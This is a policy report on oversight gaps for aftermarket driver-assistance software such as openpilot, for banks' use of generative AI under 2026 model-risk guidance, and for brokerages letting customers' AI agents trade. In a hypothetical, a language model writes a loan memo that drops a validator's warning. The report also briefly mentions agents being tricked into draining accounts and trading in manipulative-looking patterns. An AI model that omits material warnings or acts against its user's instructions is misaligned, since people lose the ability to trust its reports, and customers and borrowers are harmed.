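Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Self-Driving Systems Are A Menace To Your Safety* contrasts aftermarket systems with those of car makers, which it describes as governed by ISO 26262, an engineering standard for electronic safety systems. But US law does not require car makers to follow ISO 26262. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) points out that there is no standardised way to evaluate the safety of Level 2 systems. Factory systems, like aftermarket ones, may reach the road without an outside test.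 The clearer difference is that a car maker chooses all the parts, can test them together and answers for the whole car.

### Certification and the definition of equipment

An investigator in the United States can start with the federal safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and car makers certify their vehicles against. These standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and lights, but not how well a Level 2 system follows a lane or detects a stopped car.

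Makers of added parts have a lighter duty. Fletcher, in *Are ADAS Regulations on the Horizon*, written for the aftermarket trade body SEMA, writes that by offering a part for sale, a company certifies that the part will not take a vehicle out of compliance. The company should have tests, engineering analysis or simulations to back this up, but NHTSA won't ask for them unless it learns of a safety problem. A maker could meet this duty by showing that the car's brakes and mirrors still comply, without any evidence of how its software responds to stopped lorries.

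The next step is to check whether the product is "motor vehicle equipment". Under the U.S. Code, this includes any part or component "manufactured or sold" to replace or improve part of a vehicle, or as an accessory or addition to one. A device with a harness for a particular Honda clearly fits this definition. Free software can also qualify, because the "or" means a component does not have to be sold. NHTSA (2016) stated in an enforcement bulletin that it treats software and later updates as equipment, whether they come with a new car or afterwards. Some companies had disputed this in their comments on the draft. The bulletin does not bind a court, but calling openpilot "research" software does not by itself take it outside the definition.

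### Defects and recalls

NHTSA can order a recall if equipment has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers that type of equipment. In its bulletin, the agency relies on court decisions that make a defect fairly easy to establish. NHTSA must show a significant number of failures in normal operation, but they don't have to be a large share of the products in use. It doesn't have to find the engineering cause, and failures that result from foreseeable misuse by owners can count.

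NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. If openpilot repeatedly fails to brake for stopped cars, comma can argue that it warned of this limitation and that the driver should have braked. NHTSA can reply that drivers predictably stop paying attention when a system works well for hours, and that the crashes themselves show an unreasonable risk. A printed warning would be evidence in that dispute but would not settle it.

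Recall law also divides responsibility between the two makers. A defect in original equipment counts as a defect in the car, so the car maker is responsible for it. Equipment added later does not count as original, so comma, not Honda, would have to recall a faulty comma device. But Honda could be responsible for a defect in the car if a crash revealed that its steering had accepted a command above its own limit.

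Federal law requires almost nothing specific of an added system before sale. The maker needs no permission and sends no test results to NHTSA. No one has to test the device in each car it fits or approve its updates. Once the maker learns of a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and carry out a recall. It may also have to report crashes under a separate federal order. NHTSA can act on a risk before anyone is hurt, but it first has to learn of the problem. Of the four duties that define an oversight gap, US law covers reporting defects and fixing them, but largely omits testing before sale and control of changes.

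### The rule against disabling safety equipment

Another rule applies when the software is installed. Under the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair shops may not knowingly disable a feature that a car has in order to meet a federal safety standard, but the rule does not list owners.

A letter from NHTSA's acting chief counsel in 2002 explains how the duties change with the first retail sale, and Rice (1992), an earlier chief counsel, dealt with companies that own fleets. Together with the current statute, their letters give these results:

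| Who installs the system | When | Federal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer or conversion company | Before the first retail sale | Certify the car again for any standard the change affects |
| Repair shop or dealer | After the first sale | Do not disable required safety features; no new certification |
| Rental company, on its own cars | After the first sale | Do not disable required safety features |
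| Delivery company, in its own workshop | After the first sale | None under this rule |
| Private owner | After the first sale | None under this rule |

Congress extended the rule to rental companies in 2015. If Rice's reading is correct, the rule would still not apply to a delivery company that fitted openpilot to 200 vans in its own workshop, although those vans might be driven far more miles than one enthusiast's car. States can restrict owners and fleets through their own laws.

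The rule also protects a feature only once a standard requires it, as Fletcher stresses. No federal standard required the emergency braking fitted to the older Toyotas, so even a repair shop could have disconnected it without breaking this rule. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, originally with a deadline of September 2029 for most new cars. A shop that disabled the feature on a car built to meet that standard could break the rule.

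It is less clear whether a company breaks the rule by selling a kit that an owner then installs. Fletcher says it is illegal to sell a product that would take a vehicle out of compliance. But the statute forbids a manufacturer to "make inoperative" a required feature, and a company could argue that the owner did so by plugging in the kit. That argument is weak if the company instructs the owner to disconnect the feature.

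### The 2016 order and the cancelled product

NHTSA first confronted comma before the company had sold anything. In 2016 its founder, George Hotz, planned to sell the comma one, a box designed to replace the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and provide lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. On 27 October NHTSA sent a letter and a special order demanding information. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency warned it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective.

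*These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) describes NHTSA's order to comma. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, and what testing supported the answers. It also asked what comma had done to prevent unintended effects on the car, what would happen if someone plugged the device into an unsupported model, and whether owners would have to remove the mirror that a federal standard requires. Comma had until 10 November to reply or risk a fine of $21,000 a day.

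Hotz cancelled the product the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and had not attempted a dialogue. Tatarevic thought that comma could have answered the questions in a day and that nothing in the order forced it to cancel. Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) objected that much of the letter would apply equally to Tesla and other car makers. The objection is fair for the questions on roads and weather, since no standard covered any company's Level 2 system. The questions about unsupported cars and unintended effects are different because they concern a device added to another company's product.

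NHTSA's letter only "strongly" encouraged comma to delay. *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators* (Lienert and Somerville, 2016) described the choice as proving the device safe or risking a block on sales, and it may have looked that way to a small company. Legally, though, NHTSA was asking for information and had not refused an approval, because it has no authority to grant one.

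About a month later, comma published the openpilot code and plans for hardware to run it. The project's main page, *openpilot*, still describes the program as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and includes the line "This is not a product." The company's public documents now answer several of the 2016 questions, including which cars openpilot supports and when it may fail. They describe the kinds of tests comma runs but do not report how often openpilot, installed in a given car model, misses a stopped car.

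### Who is responsible for which part

A buyer today gets the hardware and software separately. Comma sells a harness and a device called the comma four. During set-up, the user enters a web address to install the software, which can be comma's release version or someone else's. Anyone can change the code and publish the result, known as a fork.

The hardware is the easiest part to regulate because Comma makes it, sells it for use in cars and can be ordered to recall it. Comma also designs the device for openpilot, sells a harness for each supported car model and publishes the address of its own software. It would therefore be hard for the company to describe the device as a general-purpose computer, though it might argue that the device does not drive a car when no driving software is installed.

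Comma's release version of the software is a slightly harder case. It is free, and its licence disclaims any warranty and requires users to cover comma's legal costs and damages if their use leads to a claim. At most, that requirement decides whether comma or the user pays. It does not limit NHTSA's powers, and a pedestrian injured by the car never agreed to it. Under the U.S. Code, even compliance with a federal safety standard does not protect a company from an ordinary injury claim.

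Responsibility is hardest to assign for forks. The statutory definition of a manufacturer has no exception for volunteers, so a person who publishes a modified steering program might count as one. That person may be anonymous, live abroad and have no money for a recall. The original developers may also be blameless if the fork changed the part that failed.

Comma sets rules for forks. Developers must not weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. If they change the safety code, they must keep comma's full set of tests, pass them all and stop using the openpilot name. Comma bans developers who break the rules, and their users, from its servers. Some forks enforce similar rules, and sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids, among other things, letting the car resume speed control automatically when the driver releases the brake. A ban penalizes developers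 who want comma's services, but it leaves the software in the car, and owners do not learn from the ban what is wrong with it.

The rules also leave much of the system unrestricted. In its explanation of the safety model, comma invites developers to change the neural network, the tuning and even the sensors, saying that functional safety does not depend on them. This is correct for the hazards that the panda controls, such as a violent steering command. But a fork with a worse neural network could stay within every limit, pass every safety test and still fail to detect a stopped police car.

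Suppose a car running a fork of openpilot fails to brake and crashes. If the fork's developer replaced the neural network, the fault probably lies in the replacement. If the network came unchanged from comma, comma may have to answer for it despite the fork's different name. A worn camera mount would suggest a fault in the hardware or installation, and if the car's factory cruise control still sets the speed, the failure to brake may have nothing to do with openpilot. The investigator therefore needs the exact software version, a list of its changes and the settings in use. The driver is likely to face the first claim. Jalopnik found anonymous Reddit posts about insurers refusing to pay after crashes with added systems, but these posts can't show how often that happens.

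### Type approval in Europe

European type approval for driver assistance relies partly on UN regulations. UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane keeping. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems more broadly. It requires driver monitoring, an audit of the maker's safety analysis, and tests on tracks and public roads. The maker must also keep reporting on the system's safety after approval.

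These approvals cover the system as the car maker installed it. Comma lists several cars sold in Europe, including a Honda Civic hybrid available only there. However, Comma's safety document mentions US standards and ISO guidelines but no European approval.

In Germany, under section 19 of the vehicle licensing regulations (StVZO), a car's operating permit expires if someone modifies the car in a way that is likely to endanger road users. Nobody may then drive it on public roads except to obtain a new permit. The permit can remain valid if the installed part has its own approval or if an official expert has inspected the modification, depending on the part.

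A device does not cancel the permit just by being new, because danger must be likely, not just possible. But an unapproved system that replaces the factory steering commands may well cancel it. An owner could ask an expert to assess the system, but would then need evidence about that device in that car. Nobody is required to produce that evidence in the United States.

The German rule also applies no matter who made the change. A German owner who modifies a car at home can lose the right to drive it, while the US federal ban on disabling safety equipment doesn't cover owners who do the work themselves. The German rule is hard to enforce, though, because an owner can take the device off the windscreen before the car's regular inspection. Getting approval for every supported model would also be expensive, and a free project that relies on volunteers might leave the market.

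### Whether added systems are better than factory ones

The case for openpilot is that it can improve a car with a poor factory system. Many older cars have lane keeping that lets them drift between the lines and no camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. Comma claims on its list of supported cars that all of them "provide a better experience than any stock system".

An earlier version of this claim had independent support. In 2020 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports ranked openpilot, running on a device called the comma two, above the factory systems it had tested, including Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. The ranking is evidence that a small company could build a better assistant than large car makers had. However, it is now six years old, and both openpilot and its competitors have changed. It also compared how the systems drove and dealt with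 drivers, not their crash rates, and a good result in one car does not show that openpilot performs as well in the hundreds of others on the list.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, told Jalopnik that systems of this type are for convenience, not safety. It had no plans to evaluate aftermarket products that control the car. Aftermarket products that only give warnings had "performed much worse" than factory ones in its tests, but that result is weak evidence about openpilot, which has different hardware and does a different job. Without IIHS evaluations, buyers lack a source of independent test results that they often have for new cars.

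SEMA supports owners' right to modify their vehicles. It also told Jalopnik that the industry had no safety validation guidelines to refer to, so a conscientious manufacturer has no agreed test to pass. NHTSA held that added systems are subject to its defect authority, and that the ban on disabling safety equipment does not apply to individuals.

The developers could strengthen their case with a test on one widely owned car. A laboratory could drive it towards a stationary target with the factory system, with comma's release version and with a popular fork, and record how often each one brakes in time. It could then repeat the runs with a distracted driver to see whether the monitoring camera alerts the driver in time to brake when the system doesn't. The results would apply only to that model and those software versions, so comma would have to repeat at least part of the test after a major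 update.

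## Deciding whether a bank's AI tool falls under its model rules

Unlike Honda, which cannot control what owners plug into their cars, a bank chooses the software its staff use on loan applications, and banking supervisors can ask about that software at any time. A bank needs a charter to operate, but this licence covers the whole firm rather than individual programs. Supervisors have written detailed guidance for one kind of software, called models. Since April 2026 that guidance has excluded generative AI, which writes text or creates other content, and agentic AI.

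The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the federal guidance. The OCC supervises national banks, while the FDIC insures deposits and supervises many state banks. The guidance does not cover brokers, whose duties come from other rules, or apply in Britain, where the Mills Review has looked at AI in retail finance.

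### What model risk management asks of a bank

A bank that lends to small firms may use a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default. If the estimates are too low, the bank can make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices. It can also lose money by misusing a sound model, for example by scoring farms with a model built on data from shops. Banks call both problems model risk, and they manage it in four main ways:

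- **Inventory.** The bank keeps a list of its models, with enough detail to understand the risks of each.
- **Independent validation.** People with no stake in the result check the model's design, data and performance.
- **Monitoring.** The bank compares predictions with events. If a model predicted that 3 per cent of borrowers would default and 6 per cent did, it needs adjusting or replacing.
- **Limits on use.** The bank restricts a model where it is known to be weak, perhaps to loans under $250,000.

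The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the American standard for this work until 2026. It told banks to list models in use, under development or recently retired, to review each one at least once a year, and to give validators enough authority to get a model changed. The OCC issued the same guidance, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divided a model into input, processing and reporting components. The reporting component turned the model's estimates into useful business information. Validators had to check all three components and make sure that reports based on a model's results were accurate and complete and gave some indication of the model's limits.

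SR 11-7 was nominally guidance, but Congress's audit office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) mentions complaints that SR 11-7 had come to be applied more prescriptively than the agencies intended, especially at community banks.

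### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The agencies added the word "complex" and dropped mathematical theories from the list. They also excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software that uses none of the listed theories.

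The larger change is in a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI models from the scope of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies don't define "generative" or "agentic", so it is unclear how they would treat a conventional scoring model that uses a language model's reading of the application as one of its inputs.

| Software used on a loan application | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
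|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that divides debt by income | No, this is simple arithmetic |
| A fixed rule that refuses applicants with too much debt | No, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
| A statistical or non-generative machine-learning score | Yes |
| A language model that reads the file and estimates the chance of default | No, this is generative AI |

The last two rows show a boundary problem of the kind Goodhart described. A bank could replace a validated score with a language model's estimate, use it for the same decisions, and no longer have guidance on validating the estimate. This may give banks an incentive to switch, but there is no evidence here that they have acted on it.

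The new guidance is also less strict about the models it covers. It does not require an annual review, and the agencies describe a model inventory as "common industry practice". Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using it earlier if it gives closer attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

### The size threshold and supervisory criticism

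The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank may still need it if it has many complex models or an unusual business. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance applies to all community banks, within its stated limits, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says it generally does not apply to banks with $30 billion or less unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

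The threshold makes sense as a measure of risk to the banking system, but it is arbitrary for borrowers. A bank with $5 billion in assets can refuse a loan because of the same faulty score as a bank with $50 billion.

Banks above the threshold don't have to follow the guidance either. The main text says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", while the FDIC's letter says more carefully that non-compliance *alone* will not. That qualification matters because, under a footnote to the main text, the agencies can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for having no inventory, but could act if the missing inventory had left a faulty model in use and the bank was making unsafe loans as a result.

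### A credit memo from a validated score

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets receives a loan application from a bakery that opened 14 months ago. A validated model puts the chance of default at 4 per cent, and the bank normally approves loans below 5 per cent. The validators had warned that the model underestimates the risk for firms less than two years old. A language model then reads the score, the application and the bank's lending policy, and writes a one-page memo that calls the bakery low-risk and recommends approval. It leaves out the validators' warning. The loan officer, who has 30 memos to read that day, signs it.

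| Step | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| The scoring model calculates 4 per cent | Yes |
| The bank relies on that score for a new firm | Yes, as a use of the scoring model |
| The language model writes the memo and recommends approval | No |
| The officer approves the loan | Only as far as the officer relies on the score |

The scoring model worked as its validators said it would, so validating it again would not reveal the problem. The second row gives an examiner the best basis for reviewing the memo. The agencies warn that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misuses it, and they say that users benefit from knowing its limits. The examiner could ask why the warning never reached the loan officer. But the guidance sets no standard for how often a language model may omit such warnings or how the bank should test it.

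The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, came closer to covering the memo, which turns an estimate into business information much as the old reporting component did. A bank could have argued that SR 11-7 covered only quantitative output, not a recommendation in prose, but a footnote still called for "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods. The 2026 footnote is less demanding and leaves the choice of appropriate controls to the bank's own risk management practices.

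Whether the language model runs before or after the scoring model also matters. If it extracted the bakery's turnover from bank statements before scoring, its mistakes would become errors in the score's inputs, and the guidance covers input quality. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article with a more favourable view of the exclusion, describes auditors following data from a generative tool through a bank's credit models and into its reserves for expected loan losses. A memo written after the score adds no data to those calculations for auditors to follow.

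### Other duties that reach the memo

The bank must still operate safely and soundly, whatever software it uses. This duty is broad enough to cover an untested memo tool, but it doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate. An examiner would have a strong case after a run of bad loans and a weaker one before it. The duty's effect also depends on how readily examiners can act on it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The request concerned AI cyber risks, but the same policies could slow a finding about a credit memo.

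Supplier oversight applies too, because most banks would buy the language model from another company, and the agencies have had separate guidance on such relationships since 2023. The model guidance also has a section on suppliers, in which the agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code and data but still expect the bank to validate the product. That section covers the purchased scoring model but not the purchased language model. A careful bank would apply the same approach to both, and its contract would require the supplier to give notice before changing the version.

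Fair-lending law covers how a bank treats applicants, whatever software it uses. When the agencies asked the industry about AI in 2021, they named a heightened risk of unlawful lending discrimination, according to American Banker's *Regulators seek industry feedback on risks and benefits of AI*. Even if a bank has tested its score for bias, its recommendations can still be biased if an applicant's name or neighbourhood affects the language model's output. The bank can check for this by submitting the same application several times with only those details changed and comparing the memos.

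These duties do least for an applicant harmed by an ordinary mistake. Suppose the memo misstates the bakery's score as 14 per cent and recommends refusal. The bank loses the profit on one loan, while the bakery may have to close. The model guidance is about financial consequences, and fair-lending law may not help if such errors fall equally on every group. Monitoring defaults won't reveal the mistake, because a refused applicant has no loan to default on. To find such mistakes, the bank has to recheck a sample of refused applications against the original scores.

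### Caution or a missing standard

In the favourable reading, the agencies left generative AI out of their new guidance because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that validation before use is "nearly impossible" for tools that suppliers update continuously and users keep finding new purposes for. It adds that a bank takes a risk by *not* using AI, for instance if slow validation delays its defences against AI-assisted hackers. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) likewise thinks examiners have tools they can use without new rules.

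The argument about validation is convincing for an open-ended assistant but much weaker for the credit memo. A bank could run 500 past applications through the tool, count the memos that misstate the score or drop a warning, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. This test would not prove the tool safe in every case, but validating a credit score doesn't provide that assurance either.

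The critical article in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator, whereas in a chain of agents, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and there may be nobody responsible for the whole chain. The article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature way to govern them. Those figures cover companies in general, so they are weak evidence about banks, which have had model validators for years. Pape reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that state attorneys general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

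The critics are right about the memo tool, at least as the guidance stood in April. Two banks could test the same tool to very different standards, and both would be consistent with the guidance. This gap is smaller than the one around an exempt medical app, because the bank is responsible for the loan.

### New questions for examiners

Examiners started asking about AI before a standard was in place. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they were doing so in routine examinations by June 2026. In September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

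The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and lists credit decisions among its uses. The OCC (2026) considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other AI. The OCC suggests classifying a tool by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The credit memo falls between the two because it is an internal draft, but a hurried officer may accept it without checking.

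Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists steps a bank may take under the framework, including recording a tool's permitted uses, assessing it before deployment and after material changes, and monitoring rare but serious failures. These steps cover much of what the April guidance left out. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) points out that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they do not have to assess themselves against it. An examiner can use the framework to ask how often the bank's memos omit a warning, but cannot cite the bank for violating it.

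In April the three agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), it was still only a plan in July, and there was no sign of it by early December. The promised request is easy to confuse with one from 2021, which asked how financial institutions used and controlled AI. The favourable reading of the exclusion depends on more guidance coming, so it becomes harder to defend the longer the agencies take to issue the request.

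## Deciding who answers when a customer's AI agent trades through a broker

A bank chooses the AI tool that writes its credit memos, but a brokerage customer can connect an agent that the broker has never examined. In the United States, brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Registration covers the firm and its conduct. The customer's agent is an outside component, and it may have decided what to buy before the broker's systems receive an order.

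### How Robinhood connects an agent to an account

The US broker Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. A customer links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to the broker through MCP, the open standard for connecting agents to outside software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer then opens a separate account, and the agent can trade only there. An agent that buys shares with the cash in that account can't lose more than the customer deposited.

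The agent can read much more than it can trade. It sees all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists. Someone who gives an agent $500 to trade may also be showing it their retirement savings. Robinhood warns on its product page for the service, *Put institutional power to work*, that shared data leaves its security environment and falls under the AI provider's terms.

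Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools an agent can call. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another places the order. Because these are separate tools, an investigator following the tracing procedure described earlier should check whether the agent simulated the order before placing it. The service began with shares only, and the comparison site Finder reports that it has since added options and crypto.

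In late September, Robinhood also put agents inside its own app for roughly 29 million customers. A customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, as Roberts reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). The instructions can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a strategy that runs overnight.

Sources differ on when the customer has to approve a trade. Robinhood lists approvals as on by default on its product page, Roberts says users can opt for them, and Finder says they are still rolling out. Robinhood also warns in its overview that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to. Anyone investigating a disputed trade needs to find out what the approval setting was on the day of the trade rather than rely on the current default.

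Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' AI agents. But InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with the agent's actions to help resolve disputes.

Robinhood tested its in-house agent on employees before release. Under its *AI Agent Agreement*, which applied only to those testers, automated tasks could run as often as every minute, and switching the agent off did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Robinhood supplied the tools, skills and interface around another company's language model, but said it did not "author or endorse" the model's responses.

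### What other brokers allow

At least ten retail brokers and trading-platform vendors connected agents to live accounts between January and June 2026, according to Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. Chmiel describes three levels of access:

| Access | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | See the account but not trade | None named |
| Human-approved | Draft orders for the customer to approve | Interactive Brokers |
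| Autonomous | Trade by itself in a separate account | Robinhood |

None of the ten brokers lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. This protects clients if someone tricks an agent into trying to empty an account, but not if the agent buys a worthless share. Nine of the ten named Claude as a model customers could use, so a weakness in Claude could affect customers of many brokers at once.

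Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That works out to about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades. Neither number measures customers' gains, losses or complaints.

### Whether the agent gives investment advice

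The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advice includes opinions on what a security is worth and whether to buy or sell it. Advisers generally must register with the SEC or a state, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first.

Robinhood's examples of customer requests to an agent range from carrying out an order to choosing investments. An agent told to buy $100 of a named share whenever its price falls by 2 per cent is following the customer's decision. An agent asked to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain has to decide which companies to buy. If a person made those choices for a fee, it would normally count as advice.

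Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and compares their suggestions to what a customer might hear from the internet or a friend. The comparison fits general information better than personalized recommendations. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, partly because the newsletter was not tailored to any reader's portfolio. An agent that reads a customer's balances and recommends trades to suit that customer is much harder to describe as a publisher.

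If an agent's output is advice, someone has to be the adviser. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, name three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users. They say the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement, which could lead to years of litigation.

The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it sells a subscription people use for everything from recipes to computer code, and that it is not in the business of advising on securities. That argument would be much weaker for a start-up that sold a "stock-picking agent". Robinhood could argue that it falls under the Act's exclusion for brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. The SEC could ask whether the fees for using the in-app agents count as special compensation.

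Robinhood also owns a registered adviser, Robinhood Asset Management, which manages portfolios for customers. A customer can therefore get one portfolio from a firm with a fiduciary duty and another from an AI agent that, in Robinhood's view, no adviser is responsible for.

### Whether the agent's maker is a broker

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a broker is a person "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". The SEC and the courts look at the whole arrangement, including whether the person earns money on each trade, handles customers' assets or finds customers for investments.

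A developer that charges a flat monthly fee and never holds customers' money has a good case that only Robinhood is the broker. The case would be weaker if the developer took a share of each trade or were paid to steer customers to a particular broker. The LexBlog article treats the question as unsettled, especially for a firm that builds the route through which software can place orders.

### Duties that stay with the registered firm

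Robinhood is a registered broker however those questions are answered, so it has to keep records, supervise its business, protect customer data and seek the best reasonably available terms for each order. A contract can't remove these duties, because section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. The customer's promise to "assume all risk" may matter in a dispute over losses, but it does not stop the SEC or FINRA from acting against the firm.

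Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that would help most with a bad investment choice, is less certain to apply. It requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation to that customer. If the agent's suggestion is not Robinhood's recommendation, the rule does not require Robinhood to ask whether the trade suits the customer.

Robinhood's responsibility for a trade may depend on whether the customer used their own agent or the one in the app. If the customer connected software that Robinhood has never seen, it is hard to say that Robinhood recommended the trade. In the app, Robinhood chooses which models are available and supplies their tools, so it can't say that it knew nothing about the agent, though it can still argue that it didn't choose the share.

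Many rules against market manipulation depend on intent, which raises another problem. LexBlog gives the example of spoofing, which in US futures law means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. An agent might place and withdraw orders in a pattern that looks like spoofing even though neither its user nor its developer planned it. The employee test terms made the user responsible for such trading even if it was unintended, but Robinhood can't decide by contract whether a court will find the intent the law requires.

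### What the market access rule stops

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers and sellers. Before an order enters the market, the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an apparently mistaken price or size, and apparent duplicates
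- block orders that break rules which apply before entry, or that involve securities the customer may not trade
- admit only authorised people and accounts

The broker must normally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The rule applies whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model produced the order.

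The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against the trading firm Knight Capital. Knight's faulty software had sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into an agent's account and asks the agent to invest cautiously, because she needs the money for a tax bill in three months. The agent decides to buy a small drug company's shares, which trade at $24. The table shows what well-designed controls would probably do with several versions of the order.

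| Order | Value | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares at $24 | $96,000 | Rejected, because it exceeds the money available |
| 40 shares at a limit of $240 | $9,600 | Rejected, because the price is far from the market |
| 100 shares at $24, sent four times in one second | $9,600 | Repeats stopped, if the controls recognise them as duplicates |
| 400 shares at $24 in a different company with a similar ticker | $9,600 | Accepted |
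| 400 shares at $24 in the company the agent chose | $9,600 | Accepted |

The last order passes the controls because the customer has the money, the price is normal and she is allowed to buy the share. But it is a poor choice for someone who asked for caution and has a tax bill due. The rule does not require anyone to compare the order with her instructions.

Some mistakes in order size also get past the broker's checks. If she had asked for $500 of the shares and the agent had ordered 500 shares, the order would have cost $12,000 and been rejected for lack of funds. At a share price of $12, the same mistake would have cost $6,000 and gone through. A broker sets its size limits for a wide range of orders, so they may not catch an error that is large for one customer.

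The rule also does not address whether a long series of valid trades makes sense. If the agent bought and sold with the whole balance once a day and lost 0.2 per cent a day to the gap between buying and selling prices, $10,000 would shrink to about $6,060 over 250 trading days, even if the market did not move. If a human broker had recommended those trades, Regulation Best Interest would have required the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the series as a whole was not excessive.

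An investigator also needs to know where the order went. Retail brokers send many orders to wholesale trading firms, which may fill them without using an exchange. The market access checks apply to the firm with access to the exchange or trading system, and that firm may not be the customer's broker.

### The questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether the agency had approved any of the launches and whether it required safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs. They also asked when an agent's developer must register, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations.

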